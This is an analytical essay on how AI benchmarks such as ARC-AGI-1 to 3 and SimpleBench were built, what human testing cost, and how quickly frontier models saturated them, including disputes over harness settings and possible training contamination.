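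ARC-AGI-2 puzzles usually combine several ideas. In one, some colored rectangles with holes serve as a key, and the solver has to recognize this and give each of the other shapes the color of the rectangle with the same number of holes. If the green rectangle has two holes, for example, a shape with two holes turns green. When ARC Prize (2025) tried puzzles of this kind on the reasoning models of the time, the models checked for symmetries and reflections but didn't treat the symbols as standing for anything.

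The Foundation's design rule is "easy for humans, hard for AI", an idea Kamradt turned into a definition of AGI. To keep the comparison fair, the puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, how to count, and basic geometry such as symmetry and whether shapes connect. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that children typically acquire these concepts before age four. The puzzles contain no words and require no facts about the world, so a lack of specialist knowledge can't explain a model's failure. Each puzzle also has its own rule, which is meant to stop anyone from preparing for it.

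### ARC-AGI-1 and its two testers

ARC-AGI-1 had 400 public training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles and 100 private puzzles for competitions, all written by people. Only two people tested the private puzzles. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle.

Those two were probably not typical. An independent study later recruited 1,729 crowdworkers, who averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. For 99% of the puzzles, at least one of the roughly ten people who tried it succeeded. The private puzzles used in competitions have generally been harder than the public ones for both people and programs, so the average person might have scored below 64% on them.

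The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles. The winning program used brute force, trying combinations of simple operations, such as rotating, cropping and recoloring, until one turned every example input into its output.

Over the next few years, companies scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, but the best score on the private puzzles was still only about 34% by early 2024. That year's competition raised it to 53.5%, or 55.5% counting a team that was ineligible for prizes because it didn't release its code. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the competition's, because o3 was tested on a different set of 100 hidden puzzles, which the Foundation keeps for testing commercial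 models. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

### Why the first test lasted five years

The Foundation's explanation, in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is that language models of that period mostly recalled and recombined patterns from their training data. They had little to recall when a puzzle showed three examples of a new rule, and making the models larger didn't help much. They needed a way to work out the rule while solving the puzzle. Some systems did this by proposing and checking candidate rules in a long chain of reasoning, and others by training briefly on the puzzle's own examples.

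The scores fit this explanation fairly well. GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model from 2025 that didn't reason before answering, got 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1, far below the o3 preview from a few months earlier.

Low interest may also have made the test last longer. The 2020 competition offered $20,000 in prizes, compared with $1.1 million in 2024, and 2025 was the first year in which all four of the leading American AI companies reported ARC-AGI scores when releasing models. A serious effort in 2021 might have scored higher than 34%. I doubt low interest accounts for most of the five years, because GPT-4.5 still did badly after the publicity.

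The test's builders did little to maintain it, using the same 100 private puzzles in every competition from 2020 to 2024. Many of these puzzles were easier than the scores implied. Chollet and colleagues found that 49% were each solved by at least one team in the first competition, mostly with brute-force search. The test therefore lasted because of about fifty puzzles written by 2019, which suggests that tasks models would keep failing took little effort to find at the time.

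### What it took to build ARC-AGI-2

Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021, more than three years before its release. The Foundation's staff and partners wrote new puzzles and added earlier ones that had not been used. They removed every puzzle that any team had solved in 2020 and designed others to target weaknesses they saw in reasoning models.

They also tested people properly this time. Between November 2024 and May 2025, members of the public came to a conference room, mostly at a venue in San Diego, and worked alone at computers for 90 minutes. The record is unusually detailed:

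| Human testing for ARC-AGI-2 | |
|---|---|
| Participants | 407 |
| Individual sessions | 515 |
| Test pairs tried | 1,848 |
| Attempts | 13,405 |
| Successful attempts | 8,277 (62%) |
| Pay per session | $115–150 |
| Bonus per solved puzzle | $5 |

A test pair is one new grid and its correct output. About a third of the puzzles had more than one test pair. Base pay for 515 sessions comes to between $59,000 and $77,000, and bonuses could have added at most $41,000. Some of that money went toward encouraging attendance, since only 70% of the people who registered turned up.

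This covers only the human-testing part of the discovery cost. Chollet and colleagues don't report how many hours the puzzle writers spent, or how many ideas they dropped because a model could already solve them. They say they wrote more puzzles than they needed because adding puzzles to the human tests was fairly cheap.

The builders kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved one or more of its test pairs within two attempts. They then compared the remaining puzzles and removed any that a single program could probably solve together. The test has three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each: a public set, a "semi-private" set for commercial models and the competition's running leaderboard, and a private set for final competition scores. Puzzles that most people solved easily went into a separate public training set and, by design, don't count toward a model's score.

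### How easy the puzzles are for people

The Foundation lists a human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2, which means that at least two people solved each puzzle. Typically nine or ten people tried each one, and the average individual scored 60%.

Even that figure may be too high for the puzzles that commercial models face. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, estimates from the Foundation's charts that about 4.8 people solved the typical semi-private puzzle, or at most 53% of those who tried it. A puzzle that 53% of people can solve would almost always meet the two-person rule, but it would meet the Google team's standard for *Humanity's First Exam*, which requires three out of four raters to solve it, only about 36% of the time.

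Some puzzles also pass the two-person rule by luck. If ten people try a puzzle that only one person in ten can solve, at least two of them will succeed about 26% of the time.

The testers' scores may understate their ability. They had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved puzzle, so it made sense to skip any that looked slow. Some puzzles are also deliberately ambiguous, so a person who found a reasonable rule could still be marked wrong, which is one reason solvers get two attempts.

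ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take people longer than ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the average at about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2, but the Foundation's earlier paper gives 2.7 minutes (about 160 seconds) for ARC-AGI-2. The increase was probably between fivefold and tenfold.

The builders kept the format and found puzzles that models failed, partly by making the puzzles harder for people. More than 300 candidates were too hard, and fewer than two people solved each one. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the ARC Prize Foundation joked that these leftovers could become "ARC-AGI-2 Extreme". Such a test might have taken models longer to solve, but it would have broken the rule that the puzzles be easy for humans.

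There may still have been many quick, easy grid puzzles that frontier models failed. Even at its most expensive setting, the o3 preview failed 12% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles it tried, and a patient search might have found many more like those. But a test made only of such puzzles would have been harder to assemble than in 2019, when almost any grid puzzle was too hard for AI.

### From 4% to 91%

At launch, models that didn't reason before answering scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2, and the Foundation estimated that the o3 preview would get about 4%. Scores then rose much faster than they had on ARC-AGI-1.

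| Date | System | Score | Puzzle set |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | o3 preview, low setting | about 4% | semi-private |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.03% | private |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | semi-private |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | semi-private |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | semi-private |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | 91.25% | private |

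The December 2025 scores come from ARC Prize (2025), and the February 2026 score comes from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026). By February, Gemini 3 Deep Think had also reached 96% on ARC-AGI-1, at about $7 per puzzle.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own, at $0.81 per puzzle. Poetiq, a startup, wrote a harness that had the model propose a solution, check it and revise it repeatedly, which raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 per puzzle. Later that month, Poetiq used the same approach with GPT-5.2 and scored 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

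Grid puzzles suit this approach because a system can check a proposed rule against each puzzle's examples. If the rule doesn't turn every example input into its output, it's wrong, and the system can try another without human help.

Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so they trailed the commercial models at first. In 2025, the best team got 24.03% on the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen won a year later with 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% target. Better open models probably account for much of the jump. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the running leaderboard with a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model. Several copies of the model independently wrote and tested small programs for each puzzle, and another step checked their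 work and revised the answers. Frieder credits many small design and training choices rather than any single idea.

At 91.25%, the winning system is far above the average person's 60%, and ARC-AGI-2 is effectively saturated.

### Signs that models had practiced

Part of the rise may have come from training on similar puzzles. When the Foundation tests a model, it presents each grid as rows of numbers, and its prompt mentions neither ARC-AGI nor colors. Yet while working on one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." In the version of ARC-AGI shown to people, 3 is green and 6 is magenta. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model's training had included a lot of ARC data. They couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had helped.

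The color names are weak evidence of cheating. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, and a model could have learned the color code from articles or software without practicing the puzzles. Knowing the code also doesn't reveal the answers to hidden puzzles, although the semi-private ones have passed through companies' systems during testing and could have leaked.

The Foundation is more concerned about large-scale practice. A company could have a model invent grid puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this for millions of puzzles. A hidden puzzle with a supposedly new rule might then closely resemble one the model had already seen. NVARC, the 2025 winner, openly relied on artificial puzzles, and Vahdati and colleagues say that year's winners needed hundreds of thousands of them to reach 24%.

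The design of ARC-AGI-2 may have made this easier. Its builders matched the difficulty of the public and private evaluation sets so that scores on one would predict scores on the other, but this also made the public puzzles better practice for the private ones. The Foundation now recommends that test builders make their private tasks substantially different from anything they publish.

The progress is real, even with practice. A system that scores 91.25% on puzzles it has never seen is doing more than recalling answers, and the Foundation treats the gains as a sign that models have become better at reasoning. But a model can score well on grid puzzles without general ability. In the 2026 competition, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch and presumably too small to do much else, scored 35.69% on the running leaderboard, higher than the 31% Gemini 3 Pro scored on its own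 a year earlier.

Changing the format is a better check on general ability. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. In March, the Foundation released a set of simple games with no instructions, and every frontier model it tested scored below 1%.

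## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions, 2025 to 2026

The Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, on March 25, 2026, a year after ARC-AGI-2. Unlike grid puzzles, the games come with no examples or stated goal, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Less than six months after the release, a frontier model had a nearly perfect score.

### How a game works

The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, they can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing changes until they act, so quick reflexes don't help.

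ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes three games that the Foundation released early, in July 2025. In ls20, the player moves around a map and has to bring a symbol to an object with a matching symbol. The symbol doesn't match at first, so the player must also discover how to transform it. A new player would probably press each key to see what moves, bump into a few objects, notice that the symbol had changed, and eventually guess the goal.

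Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, sometimes simple enough to win by pressing keys at random, and later levels combine what the player has already learned. The designers avoided numbers, letters, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green meaning "go", so general knowledge is of little use.

### Scoring by action efficiency

An AI's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs to complete it:

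level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The Foundation sets the number of human actions for a level at roughly the median among people who completed it on their first visit to the game, such as the third best of five. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3*, a person completes a level in 10 actions and an AI takes 100. The ratio is 0.1, so the AI scores 0.1², or 1%. If the AI took 20 actions, it would score 25%. A cap slightly above 100% prevents one clever shortcut from making up for several failures.

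The second level of a game counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. The total score is the average over all games.

In practice, an AI that needed 100 actions for that level would get nothing, because the official test stops a model after about five times as many actions as a human usually needs. Allowing more actions would be expensive, since a full run can already cost tens of thousands of dollars. Completing a level within the limit earns at least about 4%, so a total near zero means a model completed very few levels, not that it completed many slowly.

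For example, if every game had six levels, the first would be worth 1/21 of a game's points. A model that matched human efficiency on the first level of six of the 55 games used to test commercial models, but failed every other level, would score 0.5%, about the same as the best frontier model at launch.

### A game studio

To build the test, the Foundation set up its own game studio. The paper thanks 17 developers by name. Each game went through four stages:

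1. **Specification:** A developer described the idea, and the team reviewed it before anyone wrote code.
2. **Internal:** The developer built a prototype and tried it on colleagues.
3. **External:** Members of the public played the game.
4. **Done:** The team assigned the finished game to a public, semi-private or private set.

Thinking of ideas for games was often harder than programming them. Better coding tools can lower the cost of programming future tests, but they won't necessarily help anyone think of a good game.

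The studio's novelty rule made ideas even scarcer, because each game had to differ from existing video games and from every other game in the set. The team considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. This rule makes later games harder to invent than earlier ones, even if AI models don't improve.

The games also had to be hard to solve by random play, which wasn't always true of the preview games. A small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen, and used no language model, won a preview competition in summer 2025. It scored 12.58% on hidden games but took more than 250,000 actions. Under the studio's standard for the full test, random play should solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries, with some leniency for tutorials.

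None of the four stages required frontier models to fail a game, so the low scores at launch are more informative than low scores on a test whose builders discard every task that models solve. The launch scores suggest that the models of March 2026 would have failed almost any game of this kind, much as the programs of 2019 failed almost any grid puzzle. Most of the effort went into making the games learnable, varied and resistant to luck.

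### The cost of an accepted game

The studio tested 414 candidate games and kept 135, or about one in three. If fewer than two people completed a game, its developer could watch recordings of the sessions to see where players got stuck, then revise the game.

In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts, which took 427.9 hours. They came to a testing center in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. The sessions ran three days a week so that developers got feedback quickly. The Foundation paid participants $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for every game they completed.

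If each person came once, base pay was between $55,890 and $68,040. Dividing by 135 gives $414 to $504 per accepted game. The same calculation for ARC-AGI-2 uses the 360 puzzles in its three evaluation sets:

| | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted tasks | 360 puzzles | 135 games |
| Paid sessions | 515 | 486 (assuming one each) |
| Base pay per session | $115–150 | $115–140 |
| Base pay per accepted task | $165–215 | $414–504 |
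| Paid hours per accepted task | 2.1 | 5.4 |

By this measure, testing an accepted task cost about 2.4 times as much in ARC-AGI-3. Bonuses could have added as much as $115 per puzzle and $107 per game, which would reduce the ratio to about 1.9.

Some of these figures are uncertain. A few people may have come to more than one session, although the 2,893 attempts average only about six per person, fewer than the nine games in a typical session. The Foundation excluded very short attempts and some low-effort sessions from its data but presumably still paid for them. For ARC-AGI-2, testers also tried puzzles that ended up in the training set, so dividing by 360 overstates the cost of a usable puzzle.

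A bigger problem is that a game contains much more than a puzzle does. Each game has at least six levels, so the 135 games have at least 810. Base pay comes to at most $69 to $84 per level, well under half the figure for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The cost per failure therefore rose if we count failed games but fell if we count failed levels. Counting games is probably better, because the levels of a game share most of their rules and a model that misunderstands the first level will usually fail the rest.

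The calculation also leaves out the developers, who probably cost far more than the testers. If, for illustration, one developer spent two weeks on each candidate at $40 an hour, development would cost $3,200 per candidate and about $9,800 per accepted game, roughly 20 times the testers' base pay. The real cost could be several times higher or lower. Without that figure, nobody can say how much more an ARC-AGI-3 game cost than an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

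### How easy the games are for people

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported launch scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% means only that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed every level.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. People played them 342 times and completed them 145 times, or 42%, compared with 62% of attempts in ARC-AGI-2's human tests. In 10 of the 25 games, at least half of the players finished. Only one game, r11l, would have met the Google team's standard for *Humanity's First Exam*, which requires three in four people to succeed. The private games are probably harder, since the Foundation deliberately made the public ones easier for both people and AI.

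Completing every level is a demanding standard, and many people came close. Only 2 of 14 players finished the game bp35, but at least ten completed six or more of its nine levels, so a model that scores zero on it is failing at something most people can largely do.

The efficiency score gives partial credit for near misses like these. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. That figure represents a typical person better than 100% does, because scoring 100% requires completing every level about as efficiently as the median person who finished it.

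The Foundation's rule of two successes per task had hardly changed since ARC-AGI-2, but the tasks were longer and fewer people completed them. New failures in games may therefore have seemed easy to find partly because tasks could be harder for people and still count as easy for humans.

### From under 1% to 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster than scores on either earlier version. The table separates results by harness. The standard harness is the same for all companies, while a provider adapter lets a model use its developer's own system for managing memory.

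| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal reports the December scores. Between July and September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

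Systems built on open models did well too, even though competition rules required them to run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%. Frieder describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the running leaderboard using a single graphics processor for nine hours. The entry tried a few actions at a time and kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and any useful scripts. When the model ran out of room for its conversation history, it could go back to the files.

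### The harness dispute

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, because the model had already solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's researchers examined the model's attempts and found two problems with the harness.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies.

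Second, the harness dropped the oldest part of the history once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 screens. A late level of the game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so a model could lose the beginning of a level before reaching the end.

OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and the software summarized the history when it grew too long, instead of deleting the start. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as much text.

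François Chollet accepted much of the criticism. He told The Decoder that a company's general-purpose settings are fair if it didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and all its customers can use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but said this was acceptable if they report the settings and cost clearly. The Foundation now publishes scores for both harnesses.

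The Foundation still has a reasonable argument for the standard setup. A harness can contain a lot of human insight about a particular test, so a high score may reflect the programmer's intelligence more than the model's. In one of the Foundation's experiments, a team at Duke University built a harness that let a model search its history with code. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with or without it.

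*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a harness that has a model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The models themselves were unchanged. Very high scores on the public games call for caution, however, because anyone can study those games while designing a harness. The Foundation demonstrated the problem by releasing a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

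OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain no advice about games. They let the model remember its own reasoning, as human testers always could. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move, and could consult only a few notes, would probably do badly too.

### Whose failures they were

GPT-5.6 Sol's original failure seems to have come partly from the harness and partly from the model itself. Better memory tripled its score to 38.3%, so the harness caused much of the failure, but that score is still below the average tester's 48%.

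GPT-6 Astra's remaining failures were almost entirely due to memory. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter, so it could clearly work out the rules of nearly every game. Memory may also explain why Astra scored higher in the standard harness with its private reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at the low reasoning setting (17.5%). Without private reasoning, it may have had to do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness kept.

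The standard harness tests the skill of taking notes, because a model can write anything in its reply and read it on the next turn. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that a model can do well with good notes. A model that fails under these conditions is failing at deciding what to write down, which is a much narrower weakness than being unable to learn a simple game.

The standard harness also serves as a control, like the fixed model in the 20-round experiment. The best score with it rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in December. Small changes in settings can't explain a rise that large, so the models must have improved.

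The launch models are harder to judge because the Foundation's official tests ran them only with the standard harness. Claude Opus 4.6's success on tr87 suggests that it could have done better with more help, while its zero on bp35 suggests that memory wasn't the only obstacle. The count of failures in March 2026 therefore depended partly on software settings unrelated to the games. Someone who had spent $500 testing a game could have seen a model's failure on it disappear when OpenAI changed two of those settings.

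### The efficiency gap that closed

The Foundation expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models learned to finish the games. In its August 2025 summary of the preview, it said this measure revealed "a clear divide" between the two. The leading preview entries, for example, searched more or less at random and needed enormous numbers of actions.

With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize acknowledged that its hypothesis had been wrong about frontier AI. Models tend either to misunderstand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people do.

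Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers after the verbs referred to colored mechanisms on the screen.

The gaps in completion and efficiency closed at about the same time, so the Foundation lost the second source of failures it had hoped for. If models had finished the games inefficiently, the same 135 games could have gone on measuring a gap for years.

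People are still much cheaper. The Foundation paid testers about $12.78 in base pay for each game they tried. Astra's run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game. The official score doesn't factor in cost, but the leaderboard reports it for each run.

### Useful life and build time

Useful life is the time from a test's release to its saturation. For a rough comparison, the table counts a version as saturated when an AI system first scored about 85% on hidden tasks. Among the results described so far, each of these systems was also the first to beat the average person's score on hidden tasks.

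| Version | Time to build | Release | First score of about 85% | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | not recorded | late 2019 | December 2024 (o3 preview, 88%) | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | over 3 years | March 2025 | February 2026 (Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6%) | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | at least 8 months | March 2026 | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%) | 5 months |

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) described ARC-AGI-1 as unbeaten on December 5, 2024. That changed 15 days later, when OpenAI's o3 result came out.

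The build times are less precise. Work on ARC-AGI-2 was probably slow until the first ARC Prize competition in 2024. The eight months for ARC-AGI-3 run from the preview to the full release and leave out the time spent making the preview games. Even so, the last two versions each took longer to build than they lasted.

ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 had similar budgets for testing people, but ARC-AGI-3 lasted about half as long. Dividing base pay by useful life gives about $5,000 to $7,000 per month for ARC-AGI-2 and $10,000 to $13,000 for ARC-AGI-3. The figure for ARC-AGI-1 must be very small, since it had two testers for its private puzzles and lasted five years.

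The decline in useful life has other causes besides better models. Interest in these tests has kept growing, and Faisal reports that 8,466 teams entered the two 2026 competitions, compared with 913 in 2020. The harness matters too. No model in the December results had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, so by that measure the test's useful life is at least eight months and hasn't ended.

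None of these qualifications comes close to explaining a fall from five years to less than one. Models failed again on the new format, but only for a few months. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that the Foundation planned a new version every year through version 5. On that schedule, if each version lasts five months, the Foundation would have no unsaturated test for the other seven months of the year.

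There is already a gap between a high score on one version and the release of the next. ARC-AGI-2 came out three months after o3's high score on ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-3 came out about a month after Gemini's high score on ARC-AGI-2. According to Faisal, the Foundation aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, which would be four to seven months after GPT-6 Astra's result.

### ARC-AGI-4 and the "invention gap"

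ARC-AGI-4 is meant to measure what the organizers call the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. After Astra's result, the Foundation said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. It also noted that ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world.

The organizers distinguish inventing an idea from solving a problem that somebody has already stated precisely. They cite the recent AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis as evidence that models can solve precisely stated problems. On this view, models may still have difficulty deciding which problem to pose or which new concept would help.

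It's less clear that such tasks would be easy for ordinary people. ARC Prize (2025) said the Foundation was trying to close a gap in basic human capability and contrasted its tests with "superhuman exam questions". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* says that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery. That may be true of humanity as a whole, but most people never make a discovery, and very few could make one in a 90-minute session.

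Tasks that require smaller inventions might work. Most people can make up a game for a bored child or find a way to hold a door open without a doorstop. A designer could build a game in which the player must combine objects in a way no earlier level hinted at, and software could check whether the combination worked. But a game like that might be similar enough to ARC-AGI-3 for current models to solve.

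More open-ended tasks would be harder to check. Inventing an enjoyable game, for example, has no answer key, so people would have to judge whether each entry is new and good. They may disagree, as the checkers in *Adversarial NLI* did about sentence pairs, and paying them would add to the cost of every verified failure.

Much will depend on what the Foundation counts as easy. If it still requires only two testers in ten to solve a task, it could describe ARC-AGI-4 as 100% solvable by humans even if eight people in ten failed a typical task. Models might then fail many tasks that most people would also fail.

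## SimpleBench and other everyday trick questions in text

Building ARC-AGI-3 took a game studio and hundreds of paid testers, but people with almost no budget also find failures, often by typing an everyday question into a chatbot. The best-known collection of such questions is SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of physical and social common sense. Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, created it and published a technical report on it with a colleague, Hemang, in October 2024.

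### How SimpleBench works

SimpleBench has more than 200 questions with six options each. Most are private, but ten are available in *Simple Bench Public*. In the first of these, Beth is frying an egg and puts ice cubes in the pan: four at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third, and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five per minute. How many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute?

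The answer is 0, because the pan is hot enough to fry an egg and no cube is still whole after a minute. The options also include two numbers that come from simple arithmetic. Four minutes at five cubes per minute makes 20, and 20 − 4 − 5 leaves 11 for the third minute.

According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark's creators wanted questions that would be hard for the models of the time but fairly easy for people. They don't seem to have published how many drafts they discarded because models solved them, so nobody can work out the cost of finding the questions.

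On an early SimpleBench page, Philip claimed that even "smart highschoolers" could score 90% or more. When the team tested nine people, they averaged 83.7%. Each person answered 25 random questions, for a total of 225 answers, or only about one per question. The team acknowledged this problem and said it was small and self-funded and couldn't afford to recruit more people.

### When models passed the human baseline

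The scores below up to November 2025 come from the leaderboard on SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. The last two come from the browser company Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard from September 8, 2026.

| Model release | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.6% |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, updated | 62.4% |
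| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

Random guessing would score about 17%. GPT-4o, one of the leading models of 2024, scored 17.8%, and its smaller version scored 10.7%, probably because the wrong options seem so plausible.

Models seem to have passed the human average around September 2026, about 22 months after the technical report. The date is slightly uncertain because Tabbit couldn't recheck its figures later, and the introduction to SimpleBench still lists Claude Fable as the top model, with 81.9%. The introduction is probably out of date, since Tabbit's copy also lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%.

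The human average is a bigger source of doubt. It is based on 225 answers from nine people, so it could easily be off by 5 percentage points in either direction, even if all nine were equally good. Claude Fable 5 may therefore have matched people in June, and a larger group of people might still beat Claude Fable 5.1.

SimpleBench had a useful life of about 22 months by the 85% mark used above for the ARC-AGI versions, twice as long as ARC-AGI-2's, so money doesn't determine how long a test lasts. Keeping the questions private may have helped. Trick questions are also harder to practice on than grid puzzles, because a computer can't automatically check whether an answer shows common sense.

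### Alice's brother

In *Alice in Wonderland*, published in June 2024, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has four sisters and one brother. The answer is five, because Alice is his sister too, but models often answered four.

The researchers tried four versions with different numbers, at least 30 times each. GPT-4o did best, with 65% correct, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 43%. Most models scored below 20%, and some never got it right. Models that failed the original question could do the arithmetic, since they usually gave the correct total number of girls, which is the same number.

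GPT-4's success depended heavily on the numbers in the question. It almost always failed when Alice had four sisters and one brother, but almost always succeeded when she had four brothers and one sister. Someone who tried only the second version would have concluded that GPT-4 could solve the problem.

About three months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons before answering and solved the question nearly every time. It also solved a harder version about cousins. Nezhurina and colleagues then wrote a question about two overlapping circles of colleagues, and o1-preview's success rate fell below 80%, and below 60% for some choices of the numbers in the question. The journal version, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, reports similar trouble in two other reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini.

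The new question, about colleagues, is also quite a bit harder for people. It describes two groups, a shared member and several conditions, while the original is one sentence long. ARC-AGI-2 also kept models failing partly by giving people more to do.

### The car wash

On February 15, 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin posted the question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. He had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post then drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News.

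Opper asked 53 models the question ten times each. Thirty-three never got it right, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. GPT-5 got it right seven times. Only five models were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and, unexpectedly, the small and older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Opper counted the other 48 as below the human average of 71.5%, but two of them were right eight times out of ten, so the count should be 46.

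The question became famous as something AI couldn't do, even though several of the best models could already answer it. By contrast, every model had failed the sibling question for a few months.

Whether a model fails also depends on the text around the question. Jo found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the question wrong in all 20 tries when given no instructions, but right in 17 of 20 when told to write down the situation and the task before answering. Telling it where the car was parked helped much less, with 6 of 20 right. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 tries when given only the instructions that had worked, but in only 0% to 30% of tries when they were part of a longer prompt from a real product.

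The models have the relevant knowledge. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed that way, and the model corrected itself 19 times out of 20. The question was a strong hint, but the model couldn't have used it without knowing that the car had to be at the car wash.

### General sense or a famous question

When a model starts passing a famous question, its developer may have trained it on that question. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected this of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out after their first paper and did unusually well on the cousins question.

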